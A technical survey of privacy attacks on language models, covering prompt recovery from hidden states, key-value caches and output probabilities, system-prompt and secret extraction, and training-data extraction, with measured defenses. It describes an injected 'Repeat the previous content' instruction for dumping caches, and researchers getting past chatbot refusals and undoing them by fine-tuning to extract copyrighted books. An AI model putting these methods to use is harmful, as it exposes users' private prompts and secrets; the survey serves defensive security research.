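Like SIPIT, the earlier attack by Thomas and colleagues stops at the first close match, although Nikolaou and colleagues write that it has to score the whole vocabulary before choosing a token. SIPIT's main advance is its guarantee of exact recovery. Because of this guarantee, Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data-protection duties for prompts should also apply to stored hidden states.

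The guarantee holds only if the attacker has the model's parameters and the hidden states at every position, and if the noise in those states is small enough. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce at a given position. If noise moves the observed state by less than Δ/2, the right token's state is still the closest match. With more noise, the attack may still succeed, because noise doesn't always push the state towards the nearest wrong candidate.

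### When the attacker has only the last state

According to the theorem, the last state alone identifies the prompt, but SIPIT can't recover the prompt from that state. Without the earlier states, the attacker has nothing to check the first token against and would have to guess the whole prompt at once. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

Attackers can instead train a decoder, which recovers only an approximate text. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) estimates one hidden state of Llama 3.2 1B from electromagnetic measurements of the device running it. T5, trained on 2.68 million prompts paired with their hidden states, then generates a prompt from this estimate, much as vec2text's inverter does from an embedding. The attack aims to recover the prompt's meaning rather than its exact words.

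### Searching with gradients and choosing once

SIPIT tests real tokens throughout its search. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studies an alternative that adjusts a trial vector for up to 2,000 steps and only then looks for a matching token nearby. They attacked hidden states from GPT-2's last layer, using ten-token prompts from web pages.

The attack recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with up to 1,000 steps and the 2,000 nearest tokens as candidates, and 97.5% with up to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the larger set of candidates, but doubling the steps alone raised exact recovery to about 84%. Most failures involved common function words, whose vectors lie close to many others. The attack almost perfectly recovered words that carry more of the meaning.

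The released version of SIPIT did better on 100 prompts of the same kind, recovering all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 17.8 to 30.6 seconds for the newer method. The newer method still lets an attacker find the first wrong token without knowing the original text. After choosing each token, the attacker runs it through the model and measures how far the result is from the observed state. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger for prompts with a mistake than for those without. The attacker could then test the rest of the vocabulary at the position of the first mistake.

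### Reading a key-value cache

A provider may encrypt the connection to its users but leave the key-value cache unprotected. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shadow in the Cache* that caches can reach many gigabytes and that encrypting them would slow the service too much. Even systems that process prompts in secure hardware often move the cache outside that hardware, where the cloud provider can read it. Shared caches can also leak information through response times, although *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) found no practical way to extract whole prompts from them.

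Luo and colleagues tried three attacks on caches from 1,000 real chatbot conversations. The simplest reverses the calculation that produced the cache. At each layer, the model multiplies an input vector x by a matrix W to get the value vector v = xWᵀ, so the attacker computes

x = v(Wᵀ)⁻¹

and looks up x in the model's table of token vectors. In deeper layers, x is a mixture of information from several tokens and no longer matches a row of the table. Many newer models also use shorter keys and values to save memory, so W is not square and has no inverse.

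The collision attack avoids these problems by testing candidate tokens one at a time, as Thomas and colleagues do with hidden states. It needs the cache from only one layer. The attacker tests candidates in batches of 256 and accepts a token whose keys or values are unusually close to the stolen ones. With a fixed threshold for closeness, ROUGE-L ranged from 36 to 84 out of 100 when the attacker had the exact parameters. Some errors came from wrong tokens that passed the test by chance. When the attacker set a better threshold by first measuring typical distances on their own texts, scores rose to between 98 and 100.

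In the injection attack, the attacker loads the cache into a copy of the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content". The model then often repeats or summarises the user's text. The attack needs the cache from every layer, but it can work even if the server has deleted some entries to save space.

The table gives ROUGE-L scores, with the improved threshold for the collision attack.

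| Model under attack | Attacker's parameters | Reversal, first layer | Collision: first / middle / last layer | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Same model | 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Same model | 99 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same model | 0 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Same model | 19 | 100 / 98 / 100 | 29 |
| DeepSeek's fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | Original Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 87 / 12 / 48 | 42 |
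| Llama-2-7B | Llama-7B | 4 | 5 / 2 / 2 | 2 |

Luo and colleagues describe the collision attack as highly effective against the fine-tuned model, which is true at the first layer. At the middle layer, the attack scored 12, meaning it recovered very little, probably because small differences in the parameters add up over many layers. None of the attacks worked with the parameters of a separately trained model (last row).

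### Shuffled states and caches

Some systems shuffle hidden states before sending them, on the grounds that nobody could try every possible order. Thomas and colleagues defeated this with small changes to their attack. If a system shuffles the positions, the attacker compares each candidate with all the remaining states, since only one of them can match the next token. If it shuffles the numbers within each state, the attacker sorts both lists before comparing them. Even when a system did both, the attack recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of prompts exactly.

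KV-Cloak, which Luo and colleagues designed to protect caches, combines shuffling with secret matrices. It divides the cache into blocks of, typically, 16 tokens. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, write the protected block as

C = SP(VM + A)

where V has one row per token. The secret matrix M mixes the columns, A adds a marker to one row, P shuffles the rows and the secret matrix S mixes them. KV-Cloak chooses a new P for every block, from 16! or about 2 × 10¹³ possible orders, but reuses S, M and the marker.

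Yi and colleagues broke this by submitting a prompt that repeats a single token. In the first layer, all the rows of V are then identical and shuffling them changes nothing. Only the marker moves, so the attacker sees 16 different results instead of 16!. Subtracting one result from another cancels the repeated rows and leaves

Cᵢ − Cⱼ = (sᵢ − sⱼ)aᵀ

where a is the marker and sᵢ and sⱼ are columns of S. From these differences the attacker can work out S and the marker, and then M, because it knows which token it sent. Seeing all 16 results takes about 54 blocks on average. A probe of 2,048 tokens was enough in all 100 trials, while one of 1,024 tokens worked in 60.

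Once the attacker knows the secrets, they can unmix blocks from other users' prompts. A first-layer value vector depends only on its token, so the attacker can identify the token for each row of an unmixed block by looking the row up in a table computed from the public model. Across 3,000 real prompts and eleven models, the attack recovered every token in every complete block but not the order of tokens within a block, so Yi and colleagues had a language model arrange them. On a subset of 602 prompts, the resulting texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.947 to the originals.

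An attacker can often identify a short secret without knowing the order of the tokens. In 100 invented cases involving passwords, card numbers and similar items, the attacker used the unordered tokens to pick the right value from 100 candidates 97.5% of the time.

The attacker must be able to read the protected cache and have its own prompt processed with the same secrets as the victim's. When Yi and colleagues replaced the secrets but kept the attacker's old estimates, recovery fell from 100% to 0.4%. It returned to 100% after the attacker ran a new probe. They did not measure how often an attacker and a victim would share secrets in real services.

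## Recovering a prompt from the model's outputs

An attacker without access to hidden states or caches sees only the service's output, which is text and sometimes a few next-token probabilities. The attacker may be trying to recover the service's system prompt, or the prompt that produced an answer someone else published.

### Why probabilities reveal earlier text

A matrix W turns the last hidden state h into logits ℓ, which the softmax function rescales into probabilities p:

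ℓ = Wh, p = softmax(ℓ)

The hidden state has D numbers, and W has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. In Llama 2 7B, D is 4,096 and V is 32,000. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that two different prompts almost surely produce different last hidden states. Multiplying by W preserves the difference if the columns of W are linearly independent, and softmax discards only a constant added to every logit. So in principle, the probabilities usually identify the whole prompt.

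In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and colleagues tested how long a word continues to affect a model's next-token probabilities. They replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and compared the probabilities at later positions. A measure dominated by the most likely tokens can fall to zero later in the text, but some bits of the full probability vector still differed, and much of the word's effect was in the tiny probabilities of unlikely tokens.

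They then trained T5 to recover a prompt from one vector of probabilities. T5 takes a sequence of token vectors as input, so the attack cuts the 32,000 log-probabilities into 42 pieces and converts each into a vector. After training on about 2.3 million prompts, T5 recovered 27% of new prompts exactly from Llama 2 7B and 23% from the chat version. On kinds of prompt absent from the training data, the rate for the chat version fell to 8% for coding requests and 7% for messages from Anthropic HH, a dataset used to train assistants to be helpful and harmless.

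The attack often got names wrong. One prompt asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*. The reconstruction kept the form of the question but replaced the author, book and prize with J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize.

### Rebuilding probabilities that a service hides

Few services return all 32,000 probabilities. Some, however, let users set a logit bias, a number that the service adds to the logit of a chosen token. If the service always outputs the likeliest token, the user can search for the smallest bias βᵢ that makes token i win. At that point ℓᵢ + βᵢ equals the top token's logit, so

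pᵢ / p_top = e^(−βᵢ)

Suppose the top token is "arm" and "leg" needs a bias of 2.3 to replace it. Then "leg" is a tenth as likely as "arm". Because the probabilities must sum to one, a user who has this ratio for every token can calculate them all, even if the service reveals none. The method is slow, since recovering one probability vector from Llama 2 at 16 bits of precision takes about 512,000 queries.

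In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this faster on interfaces that also return the log-probabilities of the top few tokens. Adding a large bias to any chosen tokens lifts them into that list, and the user subtracts the bias from the result. The researchers used this to extract the matrix W, rather than a prompt, from two OpenAI models for under $20. After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive.

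### Reading several steps of output

A model's outputs occupy only a small linear subspace, so most of the numbers in a full output vector are redundant. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used this fact to obtain full vectors cheaply. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used it to recover prompts.

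Let wᵢ be the row of W for token i, and Z the sum that softmax divides by. Then log pᵢ = wᵢ·h − log Z. Subtracting the log-probability of one reference token r removes Z:

log pᵢ − log p_r = (wᵢ − w_r)·h

Repeating this for D other tokens gives D numbers, which together equal Ah for some square matrix A. If A has an inverse, these numbers determine h, and therefore all V probabilities. The attacker doesn't need to know A, because the inverter learns from examples in the same form. The researchers use 100 extra tokens, chosen at random, because some tokens have nearly redundant rows.

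For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate that this compression reduces the number of log-probabilities needed per step from 100,277 to about 4,600. An attacker can therefore collect the compressed vectors from 21 successive steps of an answer using fewer log-probabilities than one full vector requires. The table shows the percentage of prompts to Llama 2 Chat recovered exactly.

| Input to the inverter | General instructions | Coding requests | Anthropic HH |
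|---|---|---|---|
| One full vector, best version by Morris and colleagues | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| One compressed vector | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 16 steps | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| 32 steps, after training on 16 | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| 64 steps, after training on 32 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

Only the general instructions resemble the training data. Compression alone brings no clear gain, so the improvement comes from the later steps. A model tends to repeat or paraphrase its prompt as it answers, and it may not mention some parts until late in the answer. In one example, the inverter could recover "afraid" from the prompt only after the model wrote "fear". Some words become recoverable without being repeated or paraphrased, as "felt" did when the model wrote "have".

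The attack did worse on the newer Llama 3 Instruct, where it recovered 33% of general instructions and 22% of coding requests from 32 steps. It also transferred poorly between models. An inverter trained on Llama 2 7B reached a token F1 of 84% on general instructions to that model, but only 38% on general instructions to Mistral 7B.

System prompts were much harder to recover than user prompts. For real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers customised versions of ChatGPT, the BLEU score was 10.8, and it rose to 16.4 after further training on 50 examples. At that level an attacker learns what the prompt is about but recovers little of its wording.

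### When the service returns only text

Different prompts can produce the same answer. For example, "3-1" and "1+1" both lead to "2", as *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* points out. When Morris and colleagues trained an inverter on text instead of probabilities, it recovered no prompts exactly.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, gave the inverter 64 different answers to each prompt. Their method, output2prompt, encodes each answer separately and passes all the encodings together to T5's decoder, so computation grows in proportion to the number of answers. Trained on only 30,000 prompts, it recovered 21% of general instructions to Llama 2 Chat exactly, close to the rate achieved with one full vector of probabilities. Using 256 answers instead of 64 barely improved the results.

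On two collections outside its training data, output2prompt recovered almost no prompts exactly, with BLEU scores of 2.5 and 4.4. Nazir and colleagues later measured its exact recovery rate at 17% for coding requests and 1% for Anthropic HH.

To recover system prompts, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 four harmless questions, such as a request for 16 short sentences describing itself. When the system prompts were ones GPT-3.5 had written to a common format, the recovered versions scored 36.8 on BLEU and 98% on cosine similarity to the originals. On 29 real prompts from the GPT Store, BLEU fell to 6.4, but cosine similarity fell only to 90%. Nazir and colleagues stopped reporting cosine similarity because it is high for nearly every method. The attack also misses instructions that the answers never reflect. If a prompt tells the model to act as a historian until the user types a secret keyword,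 ordinary answers reveal the historian role but not the keyword instruction.

The invariant-latent-space method, Inv²A, needs the target model's parameters but less training data. It trains an encoder to convert answers into vectors that the target model can read as input, and the unchanged target model then writes out the prompt. Part of the training makes the encodings of different answers to the same prompt more similar. Given one answer per prompt, Inv²A exactly recovered an average of 10.4% of prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat across eight collections, compared with 4.0% for output2prompt. It exactly recovered 0.4% of synthetic system prompts when given eight answers for each.

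On Anthropic HH, which was outside the training data, Inv²A recovered 6.3% of prompts to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 0.75% for output2prompt. But OpenAI's GPT-4o recovered 6.2% after seeing only four answers paired with their prompts, and it beat Inv²A on two of the other three models tested. A capable general model may therefore be about as useful as a specially trained inverter on unfamiliar prompts.

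Other methods use fewer answers. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) needs five and no training. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) uses one answer and trains a model to write text backwards, so that it can continue from the start of the answer into the prompt. On 100 prompts to the small model Qwen3-0.6B, PTP had a BLEU score of 63, against 41 for the best version of output2prompt and 2 for *Reverse Prompt Engineering*. Output2prompt was slightly ahead on ROUGE-L, at 70 to 67. *PTP* also reports an "exact match" of 65%, which probably counts individual tokens rather than whole prompts. If 65% of prompts had been recovered perfectly, each would have a token F1 of 100%, so the average would be at least 65%, but the paper reports 64%.

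### Secrets in unrelated answers

A short secret can leak even when the answers have nothing to do with it. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for lists of ten random even numbers. The attacker has the model's parameters and knows the rest of the prompt. It inserts each candidate PIN s into the prompt and calculates how likely the model would have been to write the observed lists:

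score(s) = Σ_lists (1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | prompt with s, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t in a list of T tokens. The PIN changes each probability only slightly, but the changes add up over many lists. Using about 20 lists per PIN, the attack identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly among 10,000 possibilities and had 36 in its top five guesses. The researchers had removed every list that contained the PIN, a reordering of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit, so a filter that blocks copies of the secret would not have prevented the leak.

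Stronger instructions made the attack less accurate but did not stop it. In a simpler test, the attacker used one list to choose between four PINs and no PIN, where random guessing is right 20% of the time. The attacker's accuracy fell from 79% to 50% when the prompt told the model to act as if there were no password, and to 44% when the prompt warned of an audit for leaks.

The attack works only when the model's answers could plausibly vary. When the model had to choose numbers from 1 to 10, its lists were nearly identical regardless of the PIN, and accuracy dropped to chance. The attack was also weaker on other models, recovering one of six PINs from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B.

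### Restricting the probabilities

To defend against inversion, a provider can withhold all but the highest few probabilities, or return none. The trained inverter of Morris and colleagues performed poorly until it had almost the whole probability vector, which suggests that this defense works well. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) tested it against a stronger attacker who has the model's parameters. The paper's method, SODA, searches over weighted mixtures of tokens, as Song and Raghunathan did with embeddings, until the model's output matches what the attacker observed.

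The table shows the percentage of prompts that SODA recovered exactly from a 33-million-parameter model. The prompts were one to three random tokens long.

| Logits visible at each step | 1 output token | 25 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, text only | 0.7 | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| Top 1 | 1.6 | 43.8 | 69.0 |
| Top 5 | 19.5 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Top 100 | 91.8 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| All 50,257 | 99.9 | 96.2 | 94.1 |

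Truncation to five logits is therefore weak protection for a very short prompt if the attacker can observe a long answer. Three random tokens from this vocabulary contain only 47 bits, which a few precise logits can easily hold. A system prompt of 200 tokens contains far more. In a test on synthetic private data, SODA failed to recover even prompts of 15 to 24 tokens exactly, though it placed 139 private tokens correctly, less than 1% of the total.

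Hiding the logits also makes it harder to confirm a guessed prompt. When SODA was given only ten tokens of text, 49% of the prompts it accepted as matches were wrong, compared with none when it was given the top two logits at each step.

Truncation achieves little if users can still set a logit bias and use it to rebuild the missing values. Nazir and colleagues note that removing the bias option would block their attack but would also take away a feature that some customers use. They did not test this defense.

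Returning only text and setting the temperature to 0 is not foolproof, although Morris and colleagues concluded that it was the only foolproof protection. Temperature divides the logits before sampling, and at 0 the model always outputs the most likely token. Skapars and colleagues used temperature 0 in the attack listed in the table's text-only row. Temperature 0 also suits the logit-bias search, which relies on the model always choosing the most likely token.

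### Changing the temperature or adding noise

Changing the temperature offers little protection, because an attacker who knows the temperature and sees precise log-probabilities can undo the change by multiplying the differences between log-probabilities by the temperature. Morris and colleagues' inverter worked best on probabilities at temperature 1 and worse above or below it, but they had not adapted the attack to other temperatures.

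For attacks that use text outputs, the effect of temperature depends on how many answers the attacker has. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 reduced Inv²A's BLEU score from 35.4 to 30.1, since a single answer becomes less predictable. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 increased the BLEU score of output2prompt, which combines 64 answers, from 45.0 to 56.9, because more varied answers to the same prompt provide more information about it.

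Adding noise to the model's first layer was more effective against Inv²A than raising the temperature. But even the setting the researchers considered a reasonable balance lowered the BLEU score of the model's ordinary answers by about 8%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues added noise only to the logits of 22 numeric tokens. This cut recovery from four of six PINs to one, and stronger noise cut it to none. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 8.3 to 8.8 with the weaker noise and to 10.3 with the stronger. Adding the same two levels of noise to every logit raised it to 19 and 252. Six PINs are too few to establish how well the narrower defence works, and that defence would not protect a secret made of letters. The researchers recommend keeping credentials out of any context the model uses to write text that outsiders can see.

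## Extracting training text from a model's parameters

A model can leak secrets it learned in training even if no prompt contains them. Suppose the hospital trains a language model on its own notes and publishes the parameters. Anyone who downloads them can try to make the model write out passages from the notes. A model has memorised a passage if its parameters hold enough information about the passage for the model to assign it an unusually high probability. An attacker cannot extract everything a model has memorised.

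### Exposure of a planted secret

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, measured memorisation by planting random secrets, which they call canaries, in training data. In one test they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. They then ranked all billion possible nine-digit numbers by the probability the model gave them in that sentence. The planted number came first, and the runners-up differed from it by only a digit or two. Their measure is

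exposure = log₂|R| − log₂ rank

where |R| is the number of possible secrets. For a four-digit PIN there are 10,000 possibilities. If the true PIN ranks 5,000th, its exposure is 1 and the model reveals nothing useful. At rank 100 the exposure is 6.6, and at rank 1 it reaches its maximum of 13.3. Each additional point halves the number of guesses needed by an attacker who tries the likeliest PINs first.

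Exposure can reveal memorisation that ordinary use would miss. After "The random number is", the model's most likely next digit was 0, although the planted number began with 2. Always choosing the most likely digit would therefore have missed the secret, which an attacker who ranked complete numbers by likelihood would have found. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure to study fine-tuning because the metric detects slight increases in probability that never appear in the model's answers.

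Models memorised a secret much more strongly when it was repeated in the training data. When Carlini and colleagues planted a secret once in the training set of a small translation model, it became 1,000 times more likely than chance, and with four copies the model memorised it completely. They also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which trained on about a billion word sequences. A secret that occurred once had no measurable effect. With 10,000 copies, exposure reached only 10, too low for extraction. The smaller models had trained on each copy more often because they made many passes over their training data.

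In a test on a small part of the news collection, exposure peaked when the model did best on unseen text, so memorisation wasn't a sign that training had gone on too long.

### Recovery from a true prefix

Only someone who controls the training data can plant a secret in it, so researchers usually test an existing model with known training text. They take 100 tokens, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. The standard test uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) shows that greedy decoding can underestimate how much text users could extract. Suppose a model gives nearly 100% probability to every correct token in a passage except one, which gets 40% while a wrong token gets 50%. Greedy decoding never produces the passage, but a user who samples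 tokens according to their probabilities gets it about 40% of the time.

The alternative is to calculate the probability p of the whole continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = P(t₁ | prefix) × P(t₂ | prefix, t₁) × …

If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 87%, p is about 0.001. The chance that the passage appears at least once in n independent samples is

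1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) turns the formula round to find how many samples give a desired chance q of success:

n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

For a 95% chance at p = 0.001, an attacker needs about 3,000 samples.

These calculations suit an auditor who has the training text. An attacker would have to know or guess the 50 tokens before a secret, then decide which of the 3,000 continuations was real. For a hospital note, the attacker might know the patient's name and the standard opening of an admission form, but probably not the sentences just before the diagnosis.

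### Membership inference

The simplest way to tell whether a model trained on a given text is to measure the model's loss on that text, since training lowers the loss. However, a sentence like "The patient slept well" has a low loss whether or not it was in the training set. Better attacks therefore compare the loss with that of another model that never saw the text. With enough computing power, a researcher can train many models with the text x and many without it. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting measure, counterfactual memorisation, as the expected change in loss:

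average loss without x − average loss with x

Few attackers could afford this for a large model. In 2024, Duan, Suri and colleagues tested cheaper attacks in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* and found that most barely beat guessing. One reason is that large models are often trained on each text only once or a few times. Another is that many texts outside the training set closely resemble texts inside it.

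Extracting a long, distinctive passage also proves that the passage, or a close copy of it, was in the training set. A failed extraction does not prove that the passage was absent, because the model may have trained on it without memorising it, or may have memorised it in a form the attack didn't reach.

### From GPT-2 to clinical notes

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) showed that extraction works on a real model without planted secrets. The researchers had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, picked out passages that the model gave unusually high probabilities, and checked whether those passages came from its training data. They confirmed about 600 memorised sequences.

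*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) automated the check by searching the published training sets of open models. In a billion tokens of output from the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, it found 591,475 different 50-token sequences from the training set. Generating 500 times as much text raised the count to over 30 million. The low number for GPT-2 therefore reflected the search effort as well as what the model had memorised. The paper also extracted training text from ChatGPT, including a passage of just over 4,000 characters.

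The results for medical text were much weaker. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, trained BERT on about 1.2 million notes from MIMIC-III, with invented names for 27,906 patients. They then gave the model sentences such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with [blank]" and ranked possible conditions by how well they filled the blank. They scored each ranking by AUC, the chance that a condition the patient has ranks above one the patient doesn't have, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

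With conditions taken from billing codes, the standard model scored 0.61, while a ranking of conditions by how common they are, which ignored the patient's name, scored 0.93. A classifier trained on BERT's hidden states scored 0.92, but it reached 0.93 when Lehman and colleagues left out the name, so it had mostly learned which conditions are common. They also tried membership inference on the names. Their classifier scored 0.508, compared with 0.498 for an ordinary BERT that had never seen the notes.

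Only 0.3% of sentences in these notes contained a patient's last name. The researchers trained another version of the model on notes with the patient's name added to the start of every sentence. They then generated text from both versions and ranked the names in each output. Of the top 100 names from the new version, 84 belonged to patients in the notes, compared with 16 for the version trained on the unaltered notes. Repeating the names exposed more of them but still did not reliably link them to conditions.

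BERT is also a poor target for extraction because it learns to fill in blanks and does not naturally write long passages. Lehman and colleagues warn that generative models may memorise more, and advise against releasing any model trained on notes that still contain identities. Their results show only that simple attacks failed on one kind of model, so they don't establish that a hospital's chatbot is safe.

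### Whole books from production chatbots

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, attacked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 in August and September 2025. All four companies have since released newer leading models. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the initial request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers first had to get past their safeguards.

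They tried fourteen books. Eleven were in copyright and two were in the public domain, and an open model was already known to have memorised most of these thirteen. The fourteenth was a control, a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models could continue it.

To score an attack, the researchers looked for runs of words that appeared in the same order in the book and the output. They joined runs separated by only a few words, then discarded any passage shorter than 100 words. The score is the share of the book's words that fall in the remaining passages. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and the cost of the repeated requests to continue.

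| Model | Share of book recovered (%) | Longest matching passage (words) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of George Orwell's *1984*, which is still in copyright in the United States, and of *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, which are not. Most of the other attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book.

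The researchers adjusted the settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by how much they memorised. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals, so some of the apparent difference between models came from GPT-4.1's refusals. A low percentage can also be a lot of text, as the 4% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words.

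Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about the attack in September 2025. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application, but in December the attack still worked on some of the four systems. The researchers did not test the newer models.

Famous novels are unusually easy to extract because copies and quotations of them are all over the web, whereas a patient's note probably occurs once in a training set, if at all. The experiments show that a commercial model can store hundreds of pages almost word for word and that safeguards don't reliably prevent their extraction. They don't show that an attacker could recover a text that appeared only once in the training data.

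### Fine-tuning and recall

A chatbot learns to refuse requests after its main training run, and further training can undo this. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the fine-tuned models summaries of passages from 81 other copyrighted books and generated 100 versions of each passage.

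Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. After fine-tuning, the longest verbatim passage from any of the models exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels was enough to make the models reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors, and fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well. Fine-tuning on synthetic stories produced far fewer long passages. This suggests that fine-tuning gave access to text the models had already memorised.

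Tests on Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which is available in versions from before and after its chatbot training, support the same conclusion. The paper measures coverage, the share of a book's words that appear in matches of at least five words in any of the model's outputs. Coverage reached 92% for the original model and fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% for the chatbot. After the chatbot was fine-tuned on Murakami's writing, coverage rose to between 50% and 80%.

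The paper's most prominent claim, that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much less secure. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026), who also worked on the study of fourteen books, accepts the long passages as genuine but argues that the coverage figures are invalid. Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, because a fluent writer can easily match five words by chance.

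The summaries may also have supplied some of the matching words. They were about half as long as the original passages and kept the events in the same order. Cooper invents an example in which the summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo, his companion Sam, and a trip down to a marsh. A model could then write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having seen that sentence. Liu and colleagues removed five-word sequences that also appeared in the summary, but this phrase would remain because the summary contains its words in a different arrangement.

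The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* answers part of the criticism by reporting the match lengths that Cooper had found missing. When the models were fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, average coverage was 48.5%, but 77% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more, or roughly 3% of the books' text. This share was much higher for some books. In GPT-4o's output, matches of at least 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games*.

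Liu and colleagues also estimated chance coverage at 11% by comparing each book with text that the models had generated from summaries of unrelated books. This test does not measure how much coverage comes from words in a book's own summary, because a summary of one book supplies few of the words in another. A better control would be to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training ended. Liu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a summary's overlap with the original passage and the longest match it produced. This supports the conclusion that the long matches came from memorized text, but gives little support for the same conclusion about the short ones.

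Cooper estimates that generating the text from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500. The method also requires the original book, both to write the summaries and to find the matching fragments in the output. An attacker who wanted a patient's note would have the same difficulty, because a detailed summary would already contain most of what the attacker wanted to know.

### When matching text proves memorisation

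Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that extraction is good evidence of memorisation if the model generates training text with a higher probability than comparable text from outside the training set. This is a reply to researchers who consider extraction unreliable evidence because a model can generate a predictable sentence that was not in its training data.

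Cooper and colleagues show how a test without this comparison can mislead. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes the model produce a chosen text, and counts a prompt shorter than the text as a sign of memorisation. It succeeds on a well-known quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but they found that it also succeeds on a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model they tested, Llama 2 13B, was trained. Llama may well have memorised the Gretzky quotation, but this test can't establish that.

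Their own test collects N control texts that resemble the training text in source, format and length but that the model never saw. It gives every text the same kind of prompt and calculates the probability of each continuation. For a candidate text s, it then computes

p̂(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

If there are 999 controls and none scores as high as the candidate, p̂ is 1/1,000. A researcher who accepts only candidates with p̂ of at most 1/1,000 will wrongly accept, on average, no more than one in 1,000 of the unseen texts tested, provided the controls are a fair match.

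The researchers applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training set. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, half from before its training cutoff and half from after.

| Length of continuation | Training text reproduced exactly (%) | Rate expected for unseen text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54 | 1.84 |
| 50 tokens | 0.74 | 0.04 |

For ten-token continuations, the model's success rate on text it had never seen therefore accounts for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. At 50 tokens, only one control passage matched, and it turned out to have been in the training data. Such hidden copies may also explain some reports of models completing text they never trained on, because the training set can lack the exact text but contain a near-copy.

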